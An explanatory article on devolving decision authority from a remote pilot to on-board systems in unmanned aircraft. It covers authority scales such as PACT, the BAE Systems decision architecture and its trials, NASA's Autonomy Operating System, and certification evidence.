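# Handing control of an unmanned aircraft from the ground controller to an on-board system

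## What it means to give an aircraft authority

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. A person on the ground commands it, normally from a console with a map, instruments and a radio. Regulators call this person the remote pilot. Engineers often use the term ground controller, which is different from an air traffic controller, who keeps aircraft apart. Over the past few decades, on-board computers have taken over more of the flying, including holding the aircraft level, following a route, taking off and landing. For the most part, a person still chooses what the aircraft should do.

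It is harder to let an on-board system make some of those choices and act on them without the ground controller's approval. In the Cranfield University doctoral thesis *On the derivation and analysis of decision architectures for unmanned aircraft systems*, Patchett (2013) calls this devolving authority from the ground controller to the aircraft.

### The aircraft, the station and the link

The US Federal Aviation Administration defines an unmanned aircraft system as the aircraft together with its control station, control links, payload, launch and recovery equipment, and any flight termination system, a device for ending a flight that has gone wrong. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) adopts this definition. The control station may be on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft. The control link is a radio or satellite connection that carries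 commands to the aircraft and sends back its position, engine readings and camera pictures. It sometimes fails and always adds some delay. *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, a NASA simulation study by Kenny and Fern, puts the extra delay over a satellite at up to two seconds.

Air traffic control is outside the system but takes part in most flights through busy airspace. An air traffic controller issues a clearance, such as a route and height, and the ground controller has to make the aircraft comply, much as an airline pilot would.

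A ground controller can direct an unmanned aircraft in three main ways. The most direct is to fly it by hand, moving a stick and throttle and watching the result on a screen. The second is to set an autopilot, say to a heading of 270 degrees and a height of 15,000 feet, and let the on-board computer move the control surfaces. The third is to send a list of waypoints, which are points on the map with heights attached, for the aircraft to follow in order. In a more advanced version of this, the controller sends a task, such as searching a stretch of sea, and the computer works out the waypoints. Kenny and Fern give the MQ-1 Predator as an example of an aircraft flown by hand, and the much larger RQ-4 Global Hawk as one supervised through waypoints.

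Satellite links let crews sit far from their aircraft, but the delay ruled out steering in real time, so designers moved towards waypoints. According to the National Research Council, the first ground station for Global Hawk, in 1998, had no stick or rudder pedals.

A ground controller who has handed the detail of flying to the aircraft may need longer to step back in. In *NASA's UAS Integration into the NAS*, Fern, Rorie and Shively report how long pilots in a simulation took to comply with instructions from air traffic control. They needed 27 seconds with the stick and throttle, 31 with the autopilot settings and 54 with waypoints. Most of the difference was in editing time, which was 33 seconds for the waypoints, 9 for the autopilot and 1 for the stick. Some of this must be due to the software of one particular control station, since a clumsy route editor would slow anybody.

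### Authority, responsibility, capability and control

With waypoints, the ground controller no longer has to steer the aircraft, but a person still chooses the waypoints. If a line of thunderstorms builds across the route during a long patrol, a person or a system has to notice the storms, pick a way round them and change the route.

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between capability, control, authority and responsibility. *Capability* is whether the on-board system could do the job. It would need a weather radar or a weather feed, a terrain map, a reliable fuel figure, and software that can turn these into a safe route. *Control* is the steering itself, whoever or whatever is currently doing it. *Authority* is permission, so the system has authority over the diversion if it may turn the aircraft without anyone else's approval. *Responsibility* means being answerable for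 the outcome, for example when the aircraft has used the fuel it needed to get home.

An aircraft may be able to route itself around the storm without having permission to do so. If a person chooses a diversion and the computer flies every turn of it, the computer has control but no authority. A person may also have to answer for a diversion that the computer chose and completed while that person was busy with something else, though whether a court would agree is a question of liability law.

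*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), a paper on how people and machines share work, treats consistency between capability, authority, control and responsibility as an important property of a design. In the storm, for example, it would be dangerous to give authority to divert to a system that cannot detect the weather, and unfair to blame a ground controller for a turn he or she could not stop.

A ground controller can pass on only the authority that he or she holds. US aviation rules, as cited by the standards body ASTM, define operational control as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". In an airline, that authority passes from senior managers, who approve the procedures, to the dispatchers and pilots who apply them to a particular flight. In controlled airspace, an aircraft normally needs a new clearance before it leaves its route, except in an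 emergency. So even if the ground controller has given an on-board system full permission to avoid weather, the system or the ground controller would still have to request that clearance.

### Automatic or autonomous?

A very simple device could take the aircraft round the storm. Suppose engineers program the autopilot to turn 30 degrees right whenever the radar echo ahead passes a certain strength. This is an automatic system, which carries out a fixed response set in advance. It will turn right even when the gap in the clouds is on the left, and it will turn towards a mountain unless engineers have written another rule to prevent that.

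In *Decision Architectures for Uninhabited Autonomous Air Systems*, a 2007 paper from BAE Systems and Cranfield University, Patchett and Sastry argue that automatic modes suit only some circumstances and become complex and unwieldy as designers extend them. They want a system that responds sensibly to unforeseen emergencies and failures without immediately handing the problem back to a human. They call a system autonomous if it can decide and act independently, within some environment, "in pursuit of its objectives". Faced with the storm, such a system would work out several routes, compare them for fuel, time and danger, and take one.

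Patchett and Sastry take their definition of "decision" from decision theory, where it means a commitment to act, an irrevocable allocation of resources. One of their sources compares it to writing a cheque and delivering it to the payee. A computer that displays three routes round a storm therefore makes a decision only when it turns the aircraft and starts to burn the fuel. Patchett and Sastry concede that many researchers on intelligent agents (programs that pursue goals) do not accept this definition, and it is an odd one for a program that only makes plans. It is practical for an aircraft, though, because it places the decision at the point where permission matters. It also leads to one of their main requirements, that the system must be able to determine whether it has the authority to commit a decision to action. The human operator has jurisdiction over that authority, even though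 an on-board program they call the Master Executive makes the decisions.

The line between automatic and autonomous is not very firm. One way Patchett and Sastry's autonomous system might decide is by a rule of the form "if under attack, turn by 180 degrees", which on its own is as automatic as the 30-degree turn. The National Research Council's committee compared the characteristics of advanced automation and advanced autonomy and found none that clearly separates the two. Autonomous systems "usually" cope with situations beyond the routine and automated ones "rarely" do, but these are differences of degree. The committee remarked that the difference may be in the eye of the beholder, and wrote about "increasingly autonomous" systems instead.

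The committee objected to how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, defined "autonomous aircraft" in 2011. ICAO reserved the term for an unmanned aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention" in managing the flight. The committee called this unfortunate, since designers of military and civil unmanned aircraft let operators intervene whenever they are in contact with the aircraft. It proposed replacing "does not allow" with "does not require". ICAO's wording excludes any aircraft that the ground controller can overrule. The change would let the term cover an aircraft whose controller gives the on-board system real authority but can take it back, which is what most designers are trying to achieve.

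### The PACT scale

It is more useful to ask who may do what, function by function, than to rely on the label. British military researchers developed a scale for this around 2000, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, which Taylor, Brown and Dickson wrote for a 2002 NATO symposium, is the main account. It concerns fast-jet pilots who black out under acceleration or lose all sense of which way is up. Earlier researchers had proposed a "safety net" that would override such pilots until they recovered. Pilots accepted the idea cautiously, but they worried about its reliability and were especially reluctant to accept the override. PACT addressed this objection by having the pilot agree beforehand what the computer may do.

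The scale has six levels. The last column of the table applies each to the storm, with the ground controller in the pilot's place.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the human keeps | The storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | Nothing | Full authority | The ground controller spots the storm and changes the route |
| 1 At call | Give advice, only on request | Full authority | The ground controller asks for possible routes and the system supplies them |
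| 2 Advisory | Give advice unprompted | Acceptance of the advice | The system warns of the storm and suggests a route, which the ground controller enters or ignores |
| 3 In support | Give advice, and act if the human authorises it | Acceptance of the advice and authorisation of the action | The system proposes a route and flies it once the ground controller approves |
| 4 Direct support | Act on its own advice unless the human revokes the action | Power to revoke | The system announces a diversion and makes it unless the ground controller stops it |
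| 5 Automatic | Act in full | Power to interrupt | The system diverts, warns of failures, and reports on its performance only if required |

The important change comes between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, the computer may produce the better plan and even fly the aircraft, but a person puts the plan into action. From level 4, the computer has permission to do that itself.

Taylor and colleagues instead say that the pilot "retains authority and executive control" throughout and delegates *responsibility* for performing tasks. By responsibility they seem to mean the job of carrying out the task, and they were writing for pilots who disliked being overruled. Their wording is misleading for an unmanned aircraft, because at level 4 the computer receives permission, and the person may still be answerable for what it does with that permission.

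Each of the aircraft's functions can have its own level. The system might manage its radios at level 5, avoid weather at level 4 and have no authority over where to land. Taylor and colleagues call each setting a contract because it binds the computer to certain limits. They borrowed the term from air defence crews. Some contracts are the operator's preferred defaults. The operator selects others while planning the flight, or changes them in the air with a switch on the stick, a touch screen or a spoken command. The level can also change automatically, under rules the operator has agreed to.

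Their worked example is the release of chaff, the clouds of metallic strips that confuse an enemy's radar. The default is level 5, since a pilot under missile attack is busy with other tasks. Because the supply of chaff is limited, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, though not to 3 or 1, in certain circumstances, such as when less than 30 per cent remains. The pilot can look up the reasons for any change. A contract for the storm could similarly set weather diversions at level 4 as long as the new route leaves a safe fuel reserve, at level 3 if it does not, and at level 2 if the route would cross a national border.

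Taylor and colleagues also proposed how levels might rise as a pilot gets into trouble. If the pilot knows they are disoriented and is trying to cope, recovery of the aircraft's attitude goes from level 2 to level 3, and ground collision avoidance from level 3 to level 4. If the pilot can no longer cope, attitude recovery also goes to level 4. The project had demonstrated its decision support in a simpler case, in which the computer helped a busy pilot use defensive equipment and find a new route past a threat.

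*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) places the authority to change the level above the authority to act, and points out that the operator and the machine could prefer different settings at the same moment. The paper also divides each task into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that the American strategist John Boyd devised for air combat) and allows a separate setting for each. An aircraft could then watch for storms by itself and leave the choice of route to a person. In PACT, the human keeps the authority to change the level even when the computer triggers the change, because the human agreed to the rule that the computer follows. This arrangement works well as long as the rule suits the situation in which the computer applies it.

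### Consent and veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes a related scale, older and better known than PACT, with ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. At the lowest level the human does the whole job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level 6 it informs the human in time to stop it. The remaining levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the human afterwards, and at level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the human. PACT combines these upper levels into one and always lets the human interrupt. Taylor and colleagues wanted few levels, with names that military users already knew from how army units support one another.

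Both scales have a step from action on consent to action unless vetoed, at levels 3 and 4 in PACT and at 5 and 6 in Sheridan and Verplank. The computer makes the same proposal at both levels, and the human can refuse it at either, but the levels differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the ground controller is busy or cut off as the aircraft heads for a storm, an aircraft that needs consent stays on course, while one that acts unless vetoed goes round. The choice between them should therefore depend on which error would be worse. With a storm two minutes ahead, it is probably worse to do nothing. If the only way round runs through another country's airspace, a turn that nobody approved may be worse than a long delay.

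The value of a veto also depends on whether the human can use it in time. The ground controller has to see the message, understand it, decide and press something, and then the command has to travel up the link. If this takes ten seconds and the system waits only five, level 4 is in practice the same as level 5. The proposal for the disoriented pilot has the same problem, because it sets recovery at level 4, "unless revoked", when the pilot may be unconscious and unable to revoke it.

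Kenny and Fern tested a veto with a time limit. Six licensed pilots, none of whom had flown unmanned aircraft, flew a simulated one through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles and responded to alerts from TCAS II, a collision-warning system for manned aircraft that tells the pilot to climb or descend. When the pilots entered the new height themselves, they took an average of 10.75 seconds by editing a waypoint and 12.2 seconds with a control meant to be quicker. In another mode, the computer prepared the change and made it after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it. The average response in that mode took 3.45 seconds, and the pilots complied correctly with 90 per cent of the alerts, compared with 74 per cent when editing waypoints and 64 per cent with the other manual control.

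These differences are large for such a small group, but the veto may not be the only cause. The computer also worked out and entered the new height, which saved the pilots most of the work. The experiment had no mode in which the same prepared change waited for approval, so it cannot separate the effect of the veto from that of the saved typing.

### Why devolve authority, and why not

Patchett's thesis lists three obstacles to keeping unmanned aircraft under tight human control: the high cost of human operation, the possible loss of communications, and the remoteness of the operator. On cost, Saget and colleagues observed in 2008 that a single vehicle still needed several operators, while the next generation was supposed to let one operator supervise several vehicles. If communications fail as the aircraft approaches a storm, the ground controller cannot exercise authority over it, and an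 aircraft with no authority of its own can only follow whatever fixed instructions it has.

Remoteness causes problems even when the link works, because the ground controller cannot feel turbulence or hear the engine change pitch, and sees only what the sensors send down. Patchett studied accidents to manned and unmanned aircraft and concluded that this remoteness was a major contributor. He predicted that unmanned aircraft could be nearly as safe as conventional manned ones using existing technology, if designers approached the architecture differently. The prediction is encouraging, but it rests partly on what he calls a preliminary statistical model, and he had led BAE Systems' research group on autonomous systems.

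The National Research Council warned that the extra cost of designing, testing and certifying an autonomous system could cancel some or all of what operators save on trained crews. It also expected the human role to become more important as autonomy increases, because people have to design, test and monitor the system properly.

Giving an aircraft authority also affects the ground controller. Taylor and colleagues, who did not oppose automation, thought it probably always better to assist a pilot who can still cope than to replace them, even briefly. Their reasons included automation's inherent unpredictability, confusion about which mode it is in, slow recovery of control, misplaced trust and fading skills. A ground controller who has not been following the flight for the past hour is poorly prepared to judge a diversion in five seconds. Saget and colleagues add that automation meant to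 reduce the operator's workload can increase it.

The most stubborn objection is that it is hard to prove how such a system will behave. Engineers can test a fixed response against a list of cases. But according to the National Research Council, advanced autonomous systems usually respond differently to identical inputs, and their behaviour depends more on experience than on design, so passing a test today is weaker evidence of what the system will do tomorrow. Engineers also can't list the situations that nobody foresaw, and handling those is the main reason for wanting such a system.

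These objections apply more strongly to some kinds of delegation than to others. Link failure seems the strongest argument for delegation, since there is then no human judgement to displace. Cost is the weakest argument until somebody knows the price of certification. Much depends on the function being delegated, so each one raises three questions. How does authority pass to the aircraft, and how does the human get it back? When should it pass, given what the ground controller can see and how much time there is? What architecture does the on-board system need to assess its situation, recognise the limits of its permission and fail safely when it is wrong?

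## A complete on-board decision system: the BAE Systems proposal

Patchett and Sastry tried to design a single on-board system that could make most of a pilot's decisions in ordinary civil traffic, from changing route to handling a failed engine. They worked within ASTRAEA, a British research programme whose seven companies included BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Thales. The programme was worth £62 million, according to The Engineer's *Passenger aircraft flown 500 miles by ground control*. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, the programme's director, Dopping-Hepenstal, lists twelve research tasks from its first phase. One was to develop an on-board decision-making system "replicating all the reasoning functions of the pilot".

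### The case for a different architecture

In his thesis, Patchett argues that the role and responsibility of an airborne autonomous system differ so much from those of piloted and remotely piloted aircraft that it needs a different architecture. The way regulators approve aircraft gives this argument some support. Engineers consider what would happen if each of a new aircraft's functions failed to work, worked at the wrong moment or worked incorrectly. They do not include the pilot's judgement in that analysis. Patchett, Jump and Fisher point out in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (2015) that the analysis reveals little about decisions that software takes over from a pilot, because nobody certifies those decisions in a manned aircraft.

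Ordinary avionics depend on a pilot, who controls a remotely piloted aircraft over a radio link. An autonomous aircraft has to replace the pilot with software, and its designers have to decide what that software may command and how it will be checked.

Patchett judges the result by three tests that British regulators and engineers often quoted: transparency, equivalence and safety. On transparency, Simpson, Brennan and Stoker's *UAS Safety in Non-segregated Airspace* cites the Civil Aviation Authority's 2008 guidance, under which an air traffic controller should not have to do anything different for an unmanned aircraft or apply different rules to it. An aircraft would fail this test if the controller had to telephone a special control room each time it needed to turn.

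Equivalence means matching manned aircraft, both in certification and in the jobs a pilot does. Some authorities ask for "pilot equivalence". In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung interpret this as an ability to manage faults, diagnose what the aircraft has lost, predict the outcome of each option and limit the harm from false alarms. Simpson and colleagues warn that the requirements for equivalence will shift because air traffic management is changing. Under the British policy they describe, safety means no added risk to existing airspace users. An aircraft could meet this standard and still fail on transparency, for example by circling whenever its software could not determine what to do, so that controllers had to keep clearing other traffic out of its way.

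### From information to control

Patchett and Sastry began with three accounts of how people decide. In one, classical decision theory, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility of each course of action by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The decision-maker then takes the course with the highest total. The theory is clear about values and objectives, but it depends on somebody having already drawn up a list of acceptable options.

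The psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision starts earlier, when an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar kind and acts on the response that goes with it, often without comparing alternatives. This is fast, but it requires good situational awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop has much the same structure, and Patchett and Sastry treat observing and orienting as another description of situational awareness.

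The BAE Systems proposal combined all three in an information-decision-control model. The system gathers information until it understands its situation. If it recognises the situation, it can go straight to a decision. Otherwise it generates several plans, scores them against its objectives and values, and picks one. "Control" is the vehicle's action, which changes the outside world. The sensors pick up the change, and the cycle starts again.

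The model gives ten routes from information to control, and the ground controller has a part in four of them.

| Stage | What the on-board system can do | What the ground controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | Let the sensors drive the flight controls directly | Command the flight controls directly, overriding the system |
| Decision | Recognise a situation and apply the response that goes with it | Look at the situation as the system has assessed it, and decide |
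| Choice of plan | Take the plan that best fits the situation, or the one with the highest expected utility | Choose between the plans |
| Making a plan | Build a plan from a recognised situation, or from an objective such as taking off | Order a particular plan |

Patchett and Sastry believed this set was complete. Its practical advantage is that the human can step in at any stage. A ground controller who dislikes a proposed route can pick another from the list without having to steer the aircraft.

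The direct route from sensors to flight controls has a long history in robotics. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building robots from layers of simple behaviours, partly in response to designs that planned everything from the top down. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* explains that each layer runs by itself unless a higher one intervenes by inserting new information into the connections below. Brooks called this subsumption. A robot built this way reacts quickly but is poor at planning, such as working out whether it has enough fuel for a journey. Many designers therefore combine fast reactive layers with a slower one that plans. Patchett and Sastry reviewed architectures from robotics, software agents and avionics, and took key features from three of them: a three-layer robot architecture, an agent design called InteRRaP, and the avionics of J-UCAS, an American programme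 for unmanned combat aircraft.

Layers that are sensible individually can produce odd results together. Downes and Chung, at BAE Systems and Loughborough University, modelled an unmanned aircraft with three layers. One held its heading, one applied the rules of the air, and an emergency layer suppressed those rules while it turned the aircraft away from an imminent collision. In one simulated encounter, both aircraft manoeuvred legally and still came within 450 feet of each other. In another, which began from a slightly different angle, the emergency layer activated and they stayed almost 1,800 feet apart. Sometimes the two aircraft settled into flying side by side on parallel tracks at nearly the same speed. The researchers had not expected this, and studying any single layer alone would not have revealed it.

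### The Master Executive and the authority check

Patchett and Sastry set four main requirements. The system had to use a variety of decision processes, meet the certification demands on avionics, and cope competently with emergencies and unforeseen events. It also had to determine whether it had the authority to act on a decision.

The BAE Systems proposal divides the work among nine partitions, or functional subsystems, connected by a shared data bus. Most partitions have a manager with its own planner, controller or both, so the communications partition, for example, can plan its own radio changes. The Mission Master Executive handles any plan, decision or action that involves more than one partition. Together with the human at the ground station, it replaces the pilot.

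Dividing the system into partitions makes it easier to analyse, because engineers can examine the navigation software separately from the radios. It also puts a heavy load on the Master Executive, because most serious problems in flight involve several partitions at once.

The system should check its authority after choosing a plan and before committing the aircraft to it. Patchett and Sastry describe authority as "meta-control", a control over the other controls. They state the requirement in their 2007 paper but don't specify a mechanism. They had studied the PACT levels, however, and a PACT contract would be a natural choice for the Master Executive to consult. The direct route from sensors to flight controls has no decision step at which to check authority, so the ground controller would have to authorise reactions that use this route before the flight, with limits on when they may operate.

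BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* describes a layered design with reflexes for urgent dangers, tactical judgement above them and continuous replanning above that. The company considers a further layer, governance, the most important. It makes sense to keep this check simple, and BAE Systems wants it to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same answer.

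### A fuel shortage at two authority levels

The worked example below shows how the parts fit together. Its details and numbers are invented, but Patchett and Sastry planned a simulated mission with a similar problem.

An unmanned aircraft is searching the sea for the crews of wrecked yachts. It has 320 kg of fuel, burns 100 kg an hour and must land with at least 60 kg. It has 90 minutes of searching left, and its base at Sumburgh, in Shetland, is an hour away, so it has 10 kg to spare. Then a stronger headwind lengthens the flight to Sumburgh to 90 minutes. Another airfield is 45 minutes away.

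| Partition | Usual work | During the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Route and fuel plan | Finds that the aircraft would reach Sumburgh with only 20 kg, and works out other routes |
| Information | Collects, processes and stores data | Supplies the new winds and the state of both airfields |
| System health management | Diagnoses and predicts failures, and proposes remedies | Confirms that the fuel gauge is right and that there is no leak |
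| Vehicle | Hydraulics, electrical power, undercarriage, flaps, brakes | Confirms that the aircraft can use the other airfield's shorter runway |
| Air safety | Recognises and avoids weather and traffic | Checks each route for storms and other aircraft |
| Sensors | Operates the cameras and other sensors | Keeps searching, and reports how much sea remains |
| Communications | Radios and data links | Sends the proposal to the ground controller and asks air traffic control for a clearance |
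| Flight management | Steers the aircraft and runs the engines | Flies whichever route the Master Executive commits to |
| Mission Master Executive | Plans and decisions that involve several partitions | Scores the plans, checks its authority and commits |

Suppose a complete search has a 30 per cent chance of finding somebody, spread evenly over the 90 minutes. The mission planners have assigned a value of 100 to a rescue and −5 to landing away from base.

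| Plan | Fuel on landing | Chance of a find | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the search, land at Sumburgh | 20 kg | 30% | Below the fuel limit |
| Search for 66 more minutes, land at Sumburgh | 60 kg | 22% | 22 |
| Finish the search, land at the nearer airfield | 95 kg | 30% | 25 |
| Leave for Sumburgh now | 170 kg | 0% | 0 |

The Master Executive's top-ranked plan is to finish the search and land at the nearer airfield. If the planners had set the penalty for landing away from base at 10, that plan would have scored 20 and the shorter search would have ranked first. The planners therefore make part of the decision before take-off, when they set these values.

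At PACT level 3, the Master Executive needs approval to change the landing site, so it sends its proposal and keeps searching. Waiting does no harm at first, because the two best plans both begin with 66 minutes of searching. After those 66 minutes, the aircraft can no longer reach Sumburgh with its reserve intact. If the ground controller has not replied by then, the system can't keep to the original plan, which breaks the fuel limit, and it has no permission for the new one. A rule that requires consent therefore needs a fallback that the controller has approved in advance. The obvious one is to stop searching and fly to Sumburgh, giving up the last 24 minutes of the search.

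At level 4 the system announces that it will finish the search and use the nearer airfield, and it does so unless the ground controller objects. The decision becomes irreversible at the 66th minute, when the aircraft uses fuel it would have needed to reach Sumburgh. A controller watching the map would see no change then, because the aircraft keeps flying the same search pattern. The announcement therefore has to give the deadline for objecting, or the controller may discover the decision only after it can no longer be reversed.

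### What BAE Systems simulated in 2006

BAE Systems built a version of this architecture and ran it in its simulation laboratory at Warton, in Lancashire. The software ran across three computing areas, connected to a simulated vehicle and a ground control station. The laboratory could model rain, lightning and poor visibility, so the Master Executive could make decisions under realistic conditions. In December 2006 the complete system flew a routine search-and-rescue mission there for the first time.

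It flew without system health management, which the engineers had not implemented. That was a large omission for a system meant to handle emergencies. *The Use of Prognostic Health Management for Autonomous Unmanned Air Systems* explains that a fully autonomous aircraft, with nobody on board, has only its sensor readings to go on and has to reason about faults in the context of the whole mission. If the tank in the fuel example was also leaking 40 kg an hour, a Master Executive without a health manager to recognise the leak would still choose to finish the search when it should leave at once. The aircraft would then reach the nearer airfield with about 5 kg of fuel.

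For 2007 and 2008, Patchett and Sastry planned harder tests, in a simulated flight from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh through many classes of British airspace. On the way, the system would receive an order to search for survivors of an imaginary disaster in the Round Britain Yacht Race. It would have to replan its route and fuel, avoid weather and traffic, assess landing sites and deal with emergencies, with as little human help as possible.

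The proposal also includes a way to measure the system's competence. The team would study published accident and incident reports, interview aircrew about how they would respond, and work out what the system ought to do in the same situations. The team would then run those situations in real time and compare the system's responses with those of aircrew in a cockpit simulator. This is a good design because it tests judgement on problems real crews have faced. The comparison would still depend on who chose the incidents and who decided which response was better.

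BAE Systems later developed a successor. *The Development of an Advanced Autonomous Integrated Mission System* (Patchett and Ansell, 2010) describes an avionic system that includes health management, weather sensing, forced landing, collision avoidance and autonomous decision-making.

### What the accidents suggest

*A Preliminary Model of Accident Causality for Uninhabited Autonomous Air Systems* (Patchett and Sastry, 2008) linked the causes of accidents to the design of decision architectures. For his thesis, Patchett studied accidents with particular attention to how crews controlled the unmanned aircraft, to predict what kinds of accident autonomous ones might have. He also devised a new classification of the pilot's remoteness.

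In *Computational Concerns in the Integration of Unmanned Airborne Systems into Controlled Airspace*, Johnson describes an accident involving an unmanned aircraft that was circling a possible landing site. The camera operator had turned the camera 90 degrees to the side to find the site, so nobody saw the mountain ahead. The crew had set the height warning to 200 metres instead of 300 to reduce false alarms, and were used to ignoring it. Their screens showed engine data in place of the height display. A pilot on board might have seen the mountain through the window. An on-board system with a terrain map and authority to climb could also have saved the aircraft.

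Other losses had less to do with remoteness. Johnson also describes a Canadian aircraft whose engine ran on too lean a fuel mixture, probably because somebody had set a screw wrongly during maintenance. The engine gradually lost power over several flights, and nobody noticed until the day the aircraft crashed. In another case, the ground control software had frozen nine times in the three months before the loss, twice on the day itself, and the crew had got into the habit of switching the power off and on again. A health manager might have caught the failing engine, and on-board authority might help an aircraft survive a frozen console, but neither would fix the maintenance habits behind these accidents.

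Patchett's preliminary model of such accidents is Bayesian. A model of this type assigns probabilities to causes, and to an accident given each cause, so an engineer can change one probability and see how the predicted accident rate changes. He used the results to identify safety improvements and added them to his architecture. He also worked through four situations in detail: avoiding other aircraft, mission management failures, take-off and landing, and loss of communications. His prediction that the aircraft would be nearly as safe as a manned one is based on the benefits he estimated for the safety improvements.

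Simpson and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 review, put the accident rate of unmanned aircraft at 100 times that of manned aircraft. Global Hawk's rate was 1,600 accidents per million flight hours, against 0.06 for American commercial airliners. Global Hawk was then a new aircraft with few flight hours, so its rate probably reflects a handful of losses, and an airliner is a harsh comparison for a military prototype. Even so, the accident rate of unmanned aircraft would have to fall by 99 per cent to match that of manned aircraft. Better on-board decisions alone could achieve that only if poor decisions, or the controller's remoteness that led to them, had caused nearly all the accidents, and Johnson's examples suggest they had not.

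### From the laboratory to the Jetstream

ASTRAEA's first phase ended with two full-scale simulated missions, a search and rescue over Snowdonia and a freight flight from south-west Wales to Inverness. The second phase flight-tested parts of the technology. BAE Systems converted a Jetstream, a small twin-turboprop airliner, so that the pilots on board could hand control to racks of computers in the cabin. BAE Systems' *Surrogate UAV prepares for maiden flight in UK airspace* (2012) describes plans for at least 20 flights, using cameras to recognise clouds and steer the aircraft round them.

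The Jetstream had made about a dozen flights when FlightGlobal reported on the trials. Over the Irish Sea, the system had to respond to other aircraft crossing the Jetstream's path. The engineers also practised forced landings, for which the software chose suitable sites without help. Two pilots flew every take-off and landing by hand. Darren Ansell, the project's engineering manager, said these manoeuvres were relatively simple and posed no challenge for automation, though many unmanned aircraft have had accidents during them.

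In April 2013 the Jetstream flew 500 miles from Warton to Inverness in airspace shared with other traffic. A pilot on the ground commanded it, and ATI's *BAE Systems* records that a safety pilot on board monitored the flight. Dopping-Hepenstal said in DIY Drones' *Passenger plane flies 800 kilometers without a pilot* that every avoidance manoeuvre was a response to an imaginary aircraft that engineers had fed into the flight computer. When air traffic control wanted a change of route, it told the ground pilot, who instructed the aircraft.

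These were sensible precautions, but they limit what the flight can show. It demonstrated that a ground pilot could command such an aircraft over a long distance in ordinary airspace, but it did not put a Master Executive in charge of the mission, since a person made every route change. The Irish Sea flights came closer to Patchett and Sastry's idea, though they tested separate functions, such as avoiding traffic or picking a field to land in. Another ASTRAEA partner, QinetiQ, tested shared decision-making between unmanned aircraft and a remote operator in Wales, as Shephard Media's *QinetiQ demonstrates coordinated C2 of UAVs* (2013) reported.

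BAE Systems later paid about £400,000 for 17 more flights between Warton and Inverness, according to its *Engineers Begin Next Phase of Unmanned Aircraft Technologies Trials in Flying Testbed* (2016). These flights tested controlling the aircraft over a satellite link and using only cameras to avoid other aircraft and clouds. On-board pilots again flew the take-offs and landings and could take over at any time.

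### NASA's Autonomy Operating System

NASA engineers started instead from existing flight software for small spacecraft and added a pilot's knowledge piece by piece. In *Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues describe their Autonomy Operating System as a platform that runs separate applications, much as a smartphone does. The artificial intelligence components communicate by posting time-stamped logical statements in a shared database. This counts slightly against Patchett's claim that autonomy needs a different architecture, since much of the foundation was ordinary flight software, although the decision-making layer on top was new.

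That layer includes a program called Decision Maker. In one simulation, a small aeroplane had just taken off towards mountains when a sensor on its left side showed an unusually high electric current. Several faults could have caused this, such as a stuck control surface or a bad sensor. Decision Maker ordered gentle manoeuvres to find out which. The aircraft rolled normally to both sides but pitched at only 60 per cent of the expected rate, which suggested a jammed left elevator, one of the surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The program calculated that the aircraft could no longer climb steeply enough to cross the mountains and that its battery would drain faster. It compared other routes, found none that reached the destination, and chose another airport.

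Decision Maker thus did the job that was missing from the BAE Systems demonstration in 2006. It also made test manoeuvres to gather information, as a human pilot does when moving the stick to see how the aircraft responds. Even a gentle test manoeuvre may take an aircraft off its cleared height, and a check on the final plan would not cover whether the system has the authority to make one. A contract for fault diagnosis would need to set limits on such manoeuvres.

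The two designs also differ over whose permission matters. The NASA team wanted eventually to do without a ground crew, so their system adjusts its freedom to suit the air traffic controller instead of a ground controller. It can follow a series of exact headings or a looser instruction, such as one that leaves the timing of a turn to the system. It converts spoken instructions to text and the text to logical statements, from which it works out a new route. The system still interpreted the text correctly when the speech recogniser got 2 to 4 per cent of the words wrong.

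The flight tests were more modest than the project's goals. NASA flew the software on small drones, with the experimenters acting as air traffic control. A computer on the ground converted their speech to text and sent it to the drone. The jammed elevator was tested only in the laboratory, but an eight-rotor drone did replan in flight after its laser altimeter failed. Lowry and colleagues acknowledged that their system contained only a fraction of the knowledge a pilot needs.

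A system as broad as the one Patchett and Sastry proposed was still a research goal in 2026. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) found that a leading framework for managing drone missions leaves changes to the flight plan and objectives with the pilot in command. Other researchers had shown that an on-board computer can weigh several criteria when it plans a path, but only towards a single destination and without considering which landing sites are available. In the fuel example, the system has to choose an airfield as well as plan a path to it.

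### How far simulation can support the safety claim

Patchett and colleagues give certification figures that show how much evidence a regulator might want. For manned aircraft, the acceptable failure rate falls as the consequences get worse. A minor failure may happen no more than once in 1,000 flight hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Engineers widely assume that similar principles will apply to unmanned aircraft.

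A common statistical rule is that if a system runs for N hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing a rate of one in a billion per hour would therefore take three billion hours without a failure. Even showing that a system matches the airliner accident rate of 0.06 per million hours would take 50 million hours.

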